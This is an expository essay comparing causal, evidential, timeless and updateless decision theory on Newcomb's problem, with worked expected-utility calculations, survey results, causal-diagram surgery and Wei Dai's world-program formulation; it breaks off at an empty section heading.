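# Causal, evidential, timeless and updateless decision theory compared on problems of prediction, self-reference and commitment

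## Newcomb's problem and the split between causal and evidential decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will result. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should weight the value of each possible result by its probability and choose the act with the highest average, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the act cannot causally affect. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells it to choose the act with the highest expected utility when the probabilities are conditional on the agent performing that act. CDT and EDT are the two standard positions in academic philosophy. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are newer and grew out of discussions on an internet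 forum in 2009.

The differences between the four theories rarely matter for everyday choices, but they do matter when someone can predict what the agent will do, or when the agent would have gained by committing itself earlier. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money, was the first case to show this clearly, and many of the cases that separate the theories are variations on it.

### Expected utility

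Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her *acts* are studying and not studying. An *outcome* describes how things turn out in every respect she cares about, here whether she passes and whether she has any fun. A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident she is of something, and a *utility* is a number that measures how much she wants an outcome. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not, and that her utilities are as follows.

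| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 (probability 0.9) | −8 (probability 0.1) |
| Don't study | 5 (probability 0.2) | −2 (probability 0.8) |

The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has one of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

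Dominance reasoning works only if the states of the world are independent of the acts. One act *dominates* another if it has the better outcome in every state, and this is normally about as strong a reason for choosing an act as decision theory has to offer. Not studying dominates studying for the student, because it has the better outcome if she passes (5 against 1) and if she fails (−2 against −8). Yet it would be plainly wrong to conclude that she shouldn't study, because studying makes her more likely to pass.

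"Independent" can mean two things. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that one will perform the act doesn't change one's confidence in the state. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. Passing depends on studying in both senses, so the student has made a mistake on any view. But one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next one will too, although no toss affects any other. CDT and EDT conflict when an agent's own act is evidence of this kind.

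### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in the essay *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The day before, the agent was examined by a *predictor*, a being that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. Many later writers call the predictor Omega. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Its forecasts are right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The agent knows all this and cares only about money, and its utility is proportional to dollars.

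| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Some versions of the problem add conditions to exclude unrelated reasons for one-boxing. In *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, the open box burns up if the agent leaves it behind, and Omega never plays with the same person twice. So an agent cannot justify one-boxing as a way to leave the $1,000 for someone else or to build a reputation for the next round.

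### The evidential calculation

When Nozick wrote, most philosophers knew the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of a book by Ellery Eells, and Nozick presented the puzzle as a collision between Jeffrey's theory and the principle of dominance. Jeffrey's rule is what philosophers now call EDT. For an act a and possible outcomes o, it is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

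P(o | a) is the probability of o conditional on a, which is the probability that a and o both hold divided by the probability of a. The agent imagines learning that it performs a, revises all its beliefs to fit, and looks at how good the world then seems. In Newcomb's problem, learning that one takes a single box makes it 99% probable that the box is full, and learning that one takes both makes it 1% probable:

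- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. If the predictor is right with probability r, one-boxing has an expected payoff of 1,000,000r. Two-boxing has an expected payoff of 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. The agent is indifferent when r is 0.5005 and prefers one box when r is higher.

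The threshold is so low because the closed prize is a thousand times the open one. With T dollars in the open box and M possibly in the closed one, the threshold is 1/2 + T/(2M), so if the open box held $500,000 the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. This formula assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. If it is right about one-boxers with probability r₁ and about two-boxers with probability r₂, the condition for one-boxing becomes r₁ + r₂ > 1.001. For example, a predictor that always forecasts one-boxing is right 99% of the time in a population where 99% of people take one box. But r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 0, so an EDT agent who knew how it worked would take both boxes. EDT recommends one-boxing only if the forecast varies enough with the choice, which a good overall record does not guarantee.

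EDT has attractions apart from its answer here. Its formula doesn't use the notion of cause, which philosophers have long found hard to define. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also explains that the quantity in the formula is how desirable the agent finds the proposition that it performs the act. Defenders of CDT therefore have to accept that a rational agent will sometimes choose the less desirable of two acts.

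### The causal calculation

The formula for CDT differs in one place:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o).

The notation do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams, stands for an *intervention*: setting a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. In a diagram of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's state of mind on the day before to the prediction, and another from that state of mind to the choice. A third arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of the closed box. To evaluate do(one-box), delete the arrow that leads into the choice and set the choice by hand. The prediction stays as it was, and so do the contents. The probability that the box is full is then some number p, the same for both acts:

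- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 at any value of p, so a CDT agent can choose without knowing p or the predictor's accuracy.

Such an agent expects to take both boxes, so it thinks the closed box is probably empty and sets p at 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth $11,000, the same as in the evidential calculation. The two theories differ only in the value they assign to one-boxing, the act the agent is not going to perform, which is worth $10,000 by the CDT formula and $990,000 by the EDT formula.

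The first versions of CDT predate this notation. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing conditional probabilities with the probabilities of conditionals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The agent then asks how probable it is that *if it were to take one box, the box would be full*, rather than how probable a full box is given one-boxing. Because the act has no influence on the contents, this is the probability that the box is full. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978 and separated two quantities that earlier writers had both called expected utility. V measures the value of an act as news, and U measures how effective the act is in getting the agent what it wants. They argued that agents should maximise U.

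Such conditionals cause trouble when chance is involved. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, so the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to one. Lewis's 1981 version avoids this difficulty by using *dependency hypotheses*, each a complete account of how the agent's present acts can and cannot influence the things that matter to it. The agent works out the utility of an act under each hypothesis, then averages these utilities, weighted by the hypotheses' unconditional probabilities. In Newcomb's problem the two relevant hypotheses are "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do", and the calculation is the one above. Brian Skyrms had reached an equivalent formula by separating the factors an agent can influence from those it cannot. The different versions of CDT agree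 wherever their background assumptions hold, and under all of them the agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### The argument from dominance and the argument from results

The argument for taking both boxes is the student's shortcut again, in a setting where causal decision theorists think it is sound. The closed box is already either full or empty. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the agent richer. The friend will signal "take both" whatever they saw go into the closed box. The agent can therefore follow that advice without looking for the signal, and arguably without having such a friend.

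An exercise in the same book looks bad for EDT. The predictor threatens to reveal what is in the closed box unless the agent pays it £100,000. If the agent knew the contents, its choice would no longer be evidence about them, and by the EDT formula it would take both boxes. An EDT agent can foresee this. With the dollar figures used above, it values the game at $11,000 if it will see inside and $990,000 if it won't, so it pays to stay ignorant. Paying to avoid true and relevant information seems perverse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Nielsen with a 2024 result that only CDT respects the value of information. But agents who would pay end up much richer on average than agents who would look inside and take both boxes, so this objection will mainly persuade someone who already doubts that average winnings settle the matter.

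One-boxers think that average winnings show that taking one box is rational. Out of every thousand people who take one box, about 990 leave with a million dollars, while about 990 of every thousand who take both leave with $1,000. The agent wants only money and can choose which group to join. Philosophers often call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument.

Causal decision theorists reply that one-boxers and two-boxers did not face the same options. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the expensive ticket does not make anyone rich. Nearly every one-boxer could have had $1,001,000 and took $1,000,000, while nearly every two-boxer had to choose between nothing and $1,000 and took the $1,000. On this view the game rewards irrationality, though philosophers dispute whether that makes the predictor unfair. Causal decision theorists still favor two-boxing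 when the predictor is infallible. Some one-boxers hold that the choice then reduces to $1,000,000 or $1,000, since no one can end up with $1,001,000 or nothing. Howard Sobel answered that even an agent certain to get the million by one-boxing would have done better by taking both boxes.

Either argument seems unlikely to persuade someone on the other side. The dominance argument requires the states to be independent of the acts, and they are only causally independent, so an evidentialist will think the argument repeats the student's mistake. The argument from results compares people whose boxes had different contents, so someone who thinks a fair comparison of acts must hold the contents fixed will not accept it.

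Many causal decision theorists concede that if an agent hears about the game before the predictor examines it, the agent should become the sort that takes one box, because that change *causes* the predictor to fill the box. *Precommitment* is a step that fixes a later choice, and a CDT agent would precommit to one-boxing if it could do so before the predictor examined it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting position, on which it is rational to cultivate the disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box. This position is consistent, but it means that a CDT agent who had no chance to prepare will take both boxes, even though it would have paid beforehand to prevent itself from doing so.

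### How people answer

Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that they split about evenly on what it was, with many on each side thinking the other side silly (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*). Philosophers were still split in 2020, when David Bourget and David Chalmers put the question to academic philosophers in the latest PhilPapers survey. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped it or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Of the remaining 1,071, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31.2% towards one, and most of the others were undecided or gave some other answer. Two-boxing was much more popular among the 48 decision theorists who answered, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This may be because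 two-boxing looks better the more one studies it, or because people who find CDT appealing are more likely to become decision theorists, and we can't determine which from the survey.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects earlier studies in which most people outside philosophy favored one-boxing. After Martin Gardner discussed the problem in *Scientific American*, 652 readers sent in their choices in 1974, and 74% of them would take one box. In a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson, 17 of the 19 participants would do the same, as would 65% of the 40 people Shafir and Tversky tested in 1992.

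The same paper reports two new experiments with opposite results. In both, participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000, with a million dollars already in their bank account if a machine had predicted that they would refuse. In the first experiment, 84.8% of 99 people refused the money, which amounts to one-boxing. In the second, 66.3% of 92 people took it. For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that the machine uses information gathered before the show, to discourage the idea that the choice causes the earlier prediction. They also recruited from a different website and replaced two comprehension questions, both about cases where the machine is right, with four that included cases where it is wrong. They suspect that the new questions caused most of the difference, but they can't be sure because they made all three changes at once. In each experiment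 they also had to exclude more than two thirds of the people they recruited, mostly for failing checks on attention or understanding. Still, such a large swing from such small changes is a good reason not to rely on ordinary people's intuitions about this problem.

### From philosophy to LessWrong

The LessWrong post on the survey calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong", and its writer was curious why academic decision theorists and those on the forum disagree so much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, started LessWrong in February 2009, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, and the site later became the main place for this debate. Part of the explanation for the disagreement is that people on the forum were asking a different question, which was what decision procedure one should write into a machine. The concession about dispositions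 matters more to a designer, who settles how the machine will choose before any predictor examines it. The predictor also needs no supernatural powers if it can read the machine's code. If the best disposition doesn't produce the best act, the designer will want to build in the disposition, and will wonder whether a better theory could reconcile the two.

That discussion led to two proposals. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the forum on 13 August 2009, and Yudkowsky's paper on TDT followed in 2010. A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation that makes its decision, wherever that computation runs. According to the AI Alignment Forum entry *Newcomb's Problem*, this output affects both the agent's choice and Omega's prediction of it, so the agent prefers the output "one-box".

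Dai's post described what others soon called UDT. An agent *updates* when it revises its probabilities after an observation, so that possibilities the observation rules out no longer count in its choice. A UDT agent instead chooses what looks best according to the beliefs it held before any observation. In the later version of the theory, it chooses a whole *policy*, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make.

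## Representing a decision as the output of a computation: timeless decision theory

TDT uses causal diagrams, as CDT does, but changes what goes into them. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) is a LessWrong summary of the theory, written in reply to Dai's complaint that Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned earlier that TDT was mainly about *logical uncertainty*. This is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, such as the value of a digit of pi that one hasn't computed. The summary's slogan is "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". To calculate anything with this slogan, an agent needs a diagram that includes the output of a computation.

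### Causal diagrams and interventions

A causal diagram has a *node* for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its *parents*, and the arrows never run in a circle. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its parents. Multiplying the right entries together gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

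P(x₁, ..., xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

Suppose the season influences both whether a garden sprinkler is on and whether it rains. Dry and wet seasons are equally likely. The sprinkler runs on 80% of days in the dry season and 20% in the wet season, and rain falls on 10% of days in the dry season and 60% in the wet season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should be 80% confident that it is the dry season and put the chance of rain at 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. Switching the sprinkler on gives no evidence about the season, so someone who does that should put the chance of rain at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

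The second figure is the probability of rain given do(sprinkler on). As in Newcomb's problem, the intervention removes the arrow into the sprinkler, so the sprinkler's factor drops out of the product above and the others stay. Writers on causality often call this *surgery*. It can change the probability of things downstream of the sprinkler, such as wet grass, but not of anything upstream.

Someone who already knows the season learns nothing more about rain from seeing the sprinkler, so the season *screens off* the sprinkler from the rain. More generally, if someone has observed everything upstream of two nodes and nothing downstream of both, the diagram treats the two nodes as independent. This rule works in the sprinkler example, but it fails for someone who hasn't worked out all the consequences of what they know.

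### Two calculators

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, considers two distant calculators set to compute 678 × 987. An observer knows the complete physical state of each machine but hasn't done the sum. If one display shows 669,186, the observer will expect 669,186 on the other. Yet the observer already knew all the physical causes of both displays, so by the screening-off rule, one display should be no evidence about the other.

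The derivation appears in Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*. The text is ten years older than that date. MIRI (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it in April of that year, and MIRI recommended it as a shorter and more precise introduction to TDT than Yudkowsky's paper. Let s₁ and s₂ be the physical states of the machines, d₁ and d₂ their displays, and k any common physical cause, such as a shared manufacturer. An ordinary causal diagram gives

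P(d₁, d₂, s₁, s₂) = Σ P(d₁ | s₁) P(d₂ | s₂) P(s₁ | k) P(s₂ | k) P(k),

where the sum runs over the values of k. The factors for the displays don't contain k, so they can move outside the sum, and what remains inside adds up to P(s₁, s₂). Dividing both sides by P(s₁, s₂) leaves

P(d₁, d₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(d₁ | s₁) × P(d₂ | s₂).

So the diagram treats the displays as independent, whatever the machines have in common. The observer thinks the third digit of each display is as likely to be even as odd, so the diagram implies a 50% chance that one display has an even third digit and the other an odd one. If both machines work, the correct probability is zero. Altair's version replaces the calculators with a Mayan device of cords and pegs and an automated abacus in Song Dynasty China, so that no contact between the builders could explain the agreement.

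Yudkowsky's 2009 post contrasts the calculators with a pair of sealed envelopes. If someone on Earth sends matching letters to Mars and Venus, opening one reveals the contents of the other, but someone who watched the sender seal them would learn nothing by opening either. The calculators' output still surprises an observer who knows everything about how they started, so the missing information can't be about their physical past.

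Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The observer assigns probabilities to the node's possible values, and seeing one display changes the probabilities for the result and therefore for the other display. The displays need separate nodes because one machine might be faulty and show a different number. The new node also behaves like an ordinary common cause when displays disagree. If two of three calculators set to compute 123 × 456 show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, an observer who knows that transistors sometimes fail will conclude that the result is probably 56,088.

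A reasoner that instantly knew all of mathematics would not need such a node, because it would already be certain of both displays. But no agent is certain of its own choice while it is still deliberating.

### The decision as a node

An agent may know its own program, its preferences and the situation it is in, and still not know what it will do, because it hasn't finished working that out. It is then in much the same position as the observer who hasn't multiplied 678 by 987. TDT treats the decision as the result of a computation and gives that result a node. The procedure, putting together *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and Altair's paper, is as follows:

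1. Draw the ordinary causal diagram of the situation.
2. Find the nodes whose values come from running a computation, and group together those that come from the same one.
3. Add a node for the result of each such computation, with an arrow to every member of its group.
4. Identify the node for the agent's own decision computation. This is the node the agent sets, in place of its physical act.
5. Take into account everything the agent has observed, including the starting state of its own computation. Then set the decision node to each option in turn by surgery, and choose the option with the highest expected utility.

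In Yudkowsky's treatment of Newcomb's problem, the agent is a man called Andy, and the predictor forecasts Andy's choice by simulating him. Simplified a little, the diagram has these nodes:

| Node | Parents |
|---|---|
| S: Andy's state the day before | none |
| C: the result of Andy's decision computation | none |
| F: the forecast | S and C |
| B: the contents of the closed box | F |
| A: Andy's act | S and C |
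| Payoff | A and B |

S has arrows to both the forecast and the act because Andy's state determines which computation he and the simulation will run. An agent that knows its own starting state is uncertain about the forecast and the act only because it doesn't know what the computation returns.

If the simulation is perfect, Andy takes one box. Setting C to "one-box" makes the forecast "one-box", so the closed box is full and Andy gets $1,000,000 by taking it. Setting C to "two-box" makes the forecast "two-box", so the closed box is empty and Andy gets $1,000 by taking both.

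TDT reaches this answer because it intervenes on C, whose effects include both the act and the forecast. Adding C to the diagram is not enough, since a causal decision theorist could accept the whole diagram and still intervene on A. That intervention cuts the arrows from S and C into the act and leaves the forecast's probability unchanged, so taking both boxes is still better by $1,000.

Nothing in the calculation runs backwards in time. The predictor simulates Andy, makes its forecast and either fills the box or leaves it empty, and Andy chooses the next day. No arrow leads from his act to the forecast. Both depend on C, a mathematical fact without a date, just as the two calculator displays depend on the product. Someone who reads 669,186 on one calculator doesn't suppose that it retroactively altered the other. Yudkowsky likewise prefers to say that Andy's decision *determines* what is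 in the box, rather than that it *changes* it, because the contents are the same before and after the choice.

Andy can't do even better by having the computation return "one-box" in the predictor's simulation and then taking both boxes, because his act is whatever the computation returns. If he takes both, the computation returned "two-box", and it did so in the simulation too. The dominance argument fails on this diagram for the same reason it failed for the student deciding whether to study. The contents of the box depend on the output Andy sets, so he can't hold them fixed while he compares his options.

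### Predictors that only probably run the same computation

Few predictors would simulate an agent perfectly, and an agent may not know how its predictor works. Yudkowsky deals with this by adding a *gating variable*, a node that controls whether the forecast depends on C. The forecast copies C when the gate is open and comes from another source when it is shut.

Let g be the probability that the gate is open, and q the probability of a "one-box" forecast when it is shut, with neither depending on C. Setting C to "one-box" makes the closed box full with probability g + (1 − g)q. Setting C to "two-box" makes it full with probability (1 − g)q. The expected payoffs are

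- One box: [g + (1 − g)q] × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: (1 − g)q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Subtracting the value of two-boxing from the value of one-boxing cancels the terms in q and leaves g × $1,000,000 − $1,000. A TDT agent therefore takes one box whenever the gate has more than a 0.1% chance of being open. If g is 0.98 and q is 0.5, the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same as in the evidential calculation.

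Whether TDT agrees with EDT depends on how the predictor achieves its accuracy. Suppose it detects a trait that agents can't observe in themselves and that correlates with one-boxing, without modeling anyone's reasoning. Its forecasts might still be right 99% of the time. EDT requires only a correlation, so an EDT agent who knows nothing that screens off the trait takes one box. In the TDT diagram, C has no arrow to the forecast, so a TDT agent takes both. TDT agrees with CDT for a similar reason in Yudkowsky's chewing gum case, where a gene causes both the habit and a disease.

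### The rule beside those of EDT and CDT

The formulas for EDT and CDT in Newcomb's problem had no term for observations, because the agent sees nothing that bears on the contents of the closed box. In general all three theories need one. With s for what the agent has observed, the expected utility of an option a is

- EDT: Σ P(o | s, A = a) × U(o)
- CDT: Σ P(o | s, do(A = a)) × U(o)
- TDT: Σ P(o | s, do(C = a)) × U(o)

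All three theories use the same utilities, and their agents update on s before comparing options. EDT conditions on the physical act A, and CDT intervenes on it. TDT also intervenes, but on C, so it does not need EDT's inference from an act to its probable causes. Strictly speaking, C is the result of running the decision computation *on the input s*, so the agent treats only copies and simulations that receive the same input as sharing its output.

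The formula in Yudkowsky's 2009 post has "this computation yields A" instead of the do(C = a) used above, and it conditions on "rest of universe" instead of s. "This" refers to the computation that the formula itself defines, and Yudkowsky would construct the reference with the technique Kurt Gödel used to build mathematical sentences about themselves. The surgery lets the agent assume an output for the computation and work out the consequences instead of running it again. This avoids an endless regress in which the agent calls its decision procedure to predict its own output, and that procedure has to do the same.

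Yudkowsky also thinks TDT explains why surgery is a legitimate way to reason about one's own choice. On Pearl's diagrams, an agent imagines its act as cut off from the rest of the universe, which is false and can lead to bad predictions. Someone about to take both boxes might reason that the contents are independent of the act, notice that half of all previous players found the million, and so expect to find it with probability one half. They would lose money betting on that. (The CDT agent described earlier avoids this mistake by first predicting its own choice and then setting p at 0.01.) In TDT, the known starting state of the computation screens off upbringing, character and everything else that shaped the decision. Only the output remains unknown, so cutting C off from other influences discards no information. An agent that sets C to "two-box" also correctly predicts an empty box.

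TDT fails on counterfactual mugging, a case in which a predictor requests payment after the agent loses a coin toss. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Timeless Decision Theory*, it fails because the agent updates, here by conditioning on s, before it calculates. The entry describes TDT as superseded by functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put forward in 2017. FDT also intervenes on the output of a computation, but can do so without updating first.

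### What the 2010 paper leaves out

Yudkowsky describes the procedure in words and postpones the formal algorithm. Some of what is missing would be hard to supply.

The paper has no method for assigning probabilities to the results of unfinished computations. The agent doesn't need one for its own node, because the surgery sets that node's value, but it does for other nodes. If it hasn't worked out a product, it can sensibly give a probability of one half to the third digit being even. It is much less clear what probability it should give to an unproved conjecture, or to the output of a rival's program that it has no time to run. Altair lists this as an open problem and points to work on logical uncertainty by other researchers.

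The paper also doesn't explain how to tell when two computations are the same. Two machines that multiply by different methods compute the same product, so one node can determine both displays. Decision procedures are harder to compare. A predictor might run Andy's program line by line, run a simplified model of it, or prove a theorem about what it returns without running it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes the theory as incomplete for computations that reason about others abstractly and for those that are only uncertainly correlated. The gating variable lets the agent represent its uncertainty about whether two computations match, but doesn't provide a way to estimate g, the probability of a match. This matters even in the standard Newcomb's problem, which doesn't specify how the predictor "examines" the agent. A 99% success rate is compatible with g = 0.98, for which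 a TDT agent takes one box, and with g = 0, for which it takes both.

Related computations raise a further difficulty. The product 678 × 988 exceeds 678 × 987 by 678, so anyone who learns one result can infer the other. A diagram that includes both products should therefore connect them, but it is unclear which way the arrow should point. For physical events, the arrow can usually follow the order in time, but neither product comes before the other. The direction matters because it determines which product changes when an agent performs surgery on the other. It is also unclear what it means to set a computation to an output it doesn't return, since this requires supposing a mathematical falsehood.

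### Who draws the arrows?

These gaps lead to the main objection to TDT as a theory of choice, which is that its diagrams may only reflect the opinions of whoever draws them. Andy takes one box because someone drew an arrow from C to the forecast. If the theory has no rule for when to draw such an arrow, someone who already favors two-boxing can leave it out and conclude that Andy should take both boxes. Yudkowsky concedes that the arrows in the 2010 paper are somewhat ad hoc, and Altair writes that placing the nodes and their probabilities "is not yet an algorithmic process".

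The reply is that CDT has the same problem. A CDT agent also can't choose until somebody gives it a causal diagram or an equivalent set of counterfactuals. Philosophers normally take these from the wording of the story, so the theory receives them, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "as mana from heaven". Working out the causal structure of the world from raw data may be as hard as building a general artificial intelligence, so it seems unfair to demand it of only one decision theory. TDT at least takes a good deal of structure from logic and standard causal diagrams.

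This reply seems right about the demand for an algorithm, but the two kinds of arrow still differ. We can test a physical arrow by experiment, for example by switching sprinklers on at random and seeing whether it rains less, but we can't assign a random value to 678 × 987 and watch what the calculators do. The calculator example shows that a reasoner with limited time needs the extra node to make good *predictions*, and a causal decision theorist has no reason to deny this. The dispute is over whether the agent should treat the node as something it can set. Doing so needs separate support, and for Yudkowsky much of it comes from how well agents do when they reason this way.

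Graphs with purely physical arrows can reproduce some of TDT's results. According to Altair, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed adding nodes for an agent's intentions, although his version did not lead similar agents to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as TDT can. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the agent's decision rule its own node. In the paper's diagram of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from this rule to the act and another to the mechanism that produces the prediction. Both can be ordinary causal arrows, since a predictor can examine the rule before making its forecast. Intervening on the rule leads to one-boxing, without any node for a mathematical fact.

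A causal decision theorist will object that the decision rule was in place yesterday, and that an agent choosing today can't intervene on yesterday. A node without a date avoids this objection. It can also give a different result when an agent faces a copy of itself. MacDermott and colleagues consider two agents with identical source code. On a physical reading, intervening on one agent's decision rule changes what its own machine produced when it compiled the code, but doesn't affect the twin's machine. On what they call a *logical-causal* reading, the intervention changes how that code compiles everywhere, so the twin's rule changes too. Someone who accepts only physical causal links can therefore reach TDT's answer in Newcomb's problem by intervening on the decision rule, but will have to treat the twin's choice as fixed.

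## Choosing a policy before taking in the evidence: updateless decision theory

By August 2009, Yudkowsky had often mentioned TDT on LessWrong but had not explained how it worked. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish it soon, and that month proposed UDT, an alternative that combined ideas discussed on the forum with a few new ones. Like TDT, UDT treats a decision as the output of a computation, but a UDT agent uses an observation only to identify which choice it is making.

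### World programs

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm can read its own source code, S, and receives an input, X, a string of bits recording all its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output, Y. The designer wants to know what S should be, so "run S" doesn't explain how to choose Y. Dai proposes working out what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other output Z.

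The most direct consequences of S returning Y on input X are mathematical. Any program that calls S on X gets Y, and someone who knows the rest of that program can work out what difference this makes. The choice also has consequences for programs that never call S but contain something logically related to it, such as a differently written subroutine that always returns the same output as S, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output.

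To apply this to ordinary decisions, Dai treats the physical universe as a program that has S somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program describes its universe, so it has a list of *world programs*, P₁, P₂ and so on, whose behavior it cares about. For Newcomb's problem with a predictor that simulates the agent perfectly, a world program might look like this:

```
def P():
    forecast = S(X)        # the predictor simulates the agent
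    closed_box = 1000000 if forecast == "one-box" else 0
    act = S(X)             # the agent chooses
    return closed_box if act == "one-box" else closed_box + 1000
```

Both calls to S have the same input, so they return the same output. The program ends with 1,000,000 if that output is "one-box" and with 1,000 if it is "two-box". TDT gives the same answer by adding a node to a causal diagram, but here the agent finds the dependence in the program. This is easy only because the predictor runs S. If the predictor used a rough model of the agent instead, the agent would have to estimate how the model's output varied with the agent's own output, which is as hard as deciding where the arrows go in a TDT diagram.

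Running a world program produces an *execution history*, a complete record of what happens in the run. The agent's utility function applies to lists of histories, one for each world program. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, it can use a probability for each program and a utility for each history. The agent also needs what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely each list of histories is if S returns a given output.

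McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. For input X, the expected utility of an output Y is

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible lists of histories E. M is the mathematical intuition, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs would produce the histories in E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities add up to one. The agent calculates the sum for every possible output and returns the one with the highest value. This version of the theory is now called UDT 1.0.

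The proposal leaves several problems unsolved. Dai had no method for handling uncertainty about mathematics, and so no way to construct M. Dai described maximising expected utility under such uncertainty as a placeholder. Dai also did not know how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs without distorting them. It is also unclear which programs belong on the list. Dai suggested including every mathematical structure by default, because we can't rule out that all of them physically exist.

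### Prediction without updating

In McAllister's formula, X identifies the output that the agent is considering. X doesn't serve as evidence, so the agent never discards a world program for being inconsistent with it. Dai used the example of an urn of colored balls to show that agents following this theory can still learn.

An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting any back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that came up. The agent's input is the list of colors drawn so far, and it wants the highest expected total score.

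There are 252 possible orders of the colors, all equally likely. Suppose the agent is choosing what to say when its input is "red, red". Of the 252 orders, 56 begin with two reds. The third ball is red in 21 of these and white in 35. If the agent answers q, this answer contributes

21 × log q + 35 × log(1 − q)

to its total score over all the orders. The expression is largest when q is 21/56, or 0.375. In the other 196 orders the agent never receives this input, so its answer has no effect on its score there.

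An agent that updated would get the same number by noticing that three of the eight remaining balls are red, and the two methods agree at every draw. An agent using either method ends with a total score of about −7.98, whatever the order of the balls, while one that always answers one half ends with −10.

More generally, if a world program runs the same way whatever S returns on X, it adds the same amount to the expected utility of every output, so the agent can leave it out. Usually, the programs that the output affects are exactly those in which the agent observes X, so leaving out the others has the same effect as updating on X. An updating agent also divides by the total probability of the remaining programs, but this doesn't change which output is best.

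UDT differs from updating when the agent never observes X in some world program but its output on X still affects what happens there. This can happen if the program contains a predictor that computes what the agent would do on observing X. An updating agent that observes X excludes this program, while a UDT agent still counts it. This is why a UDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging and a TDT agent, which updates, does not.

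### The numbered copies

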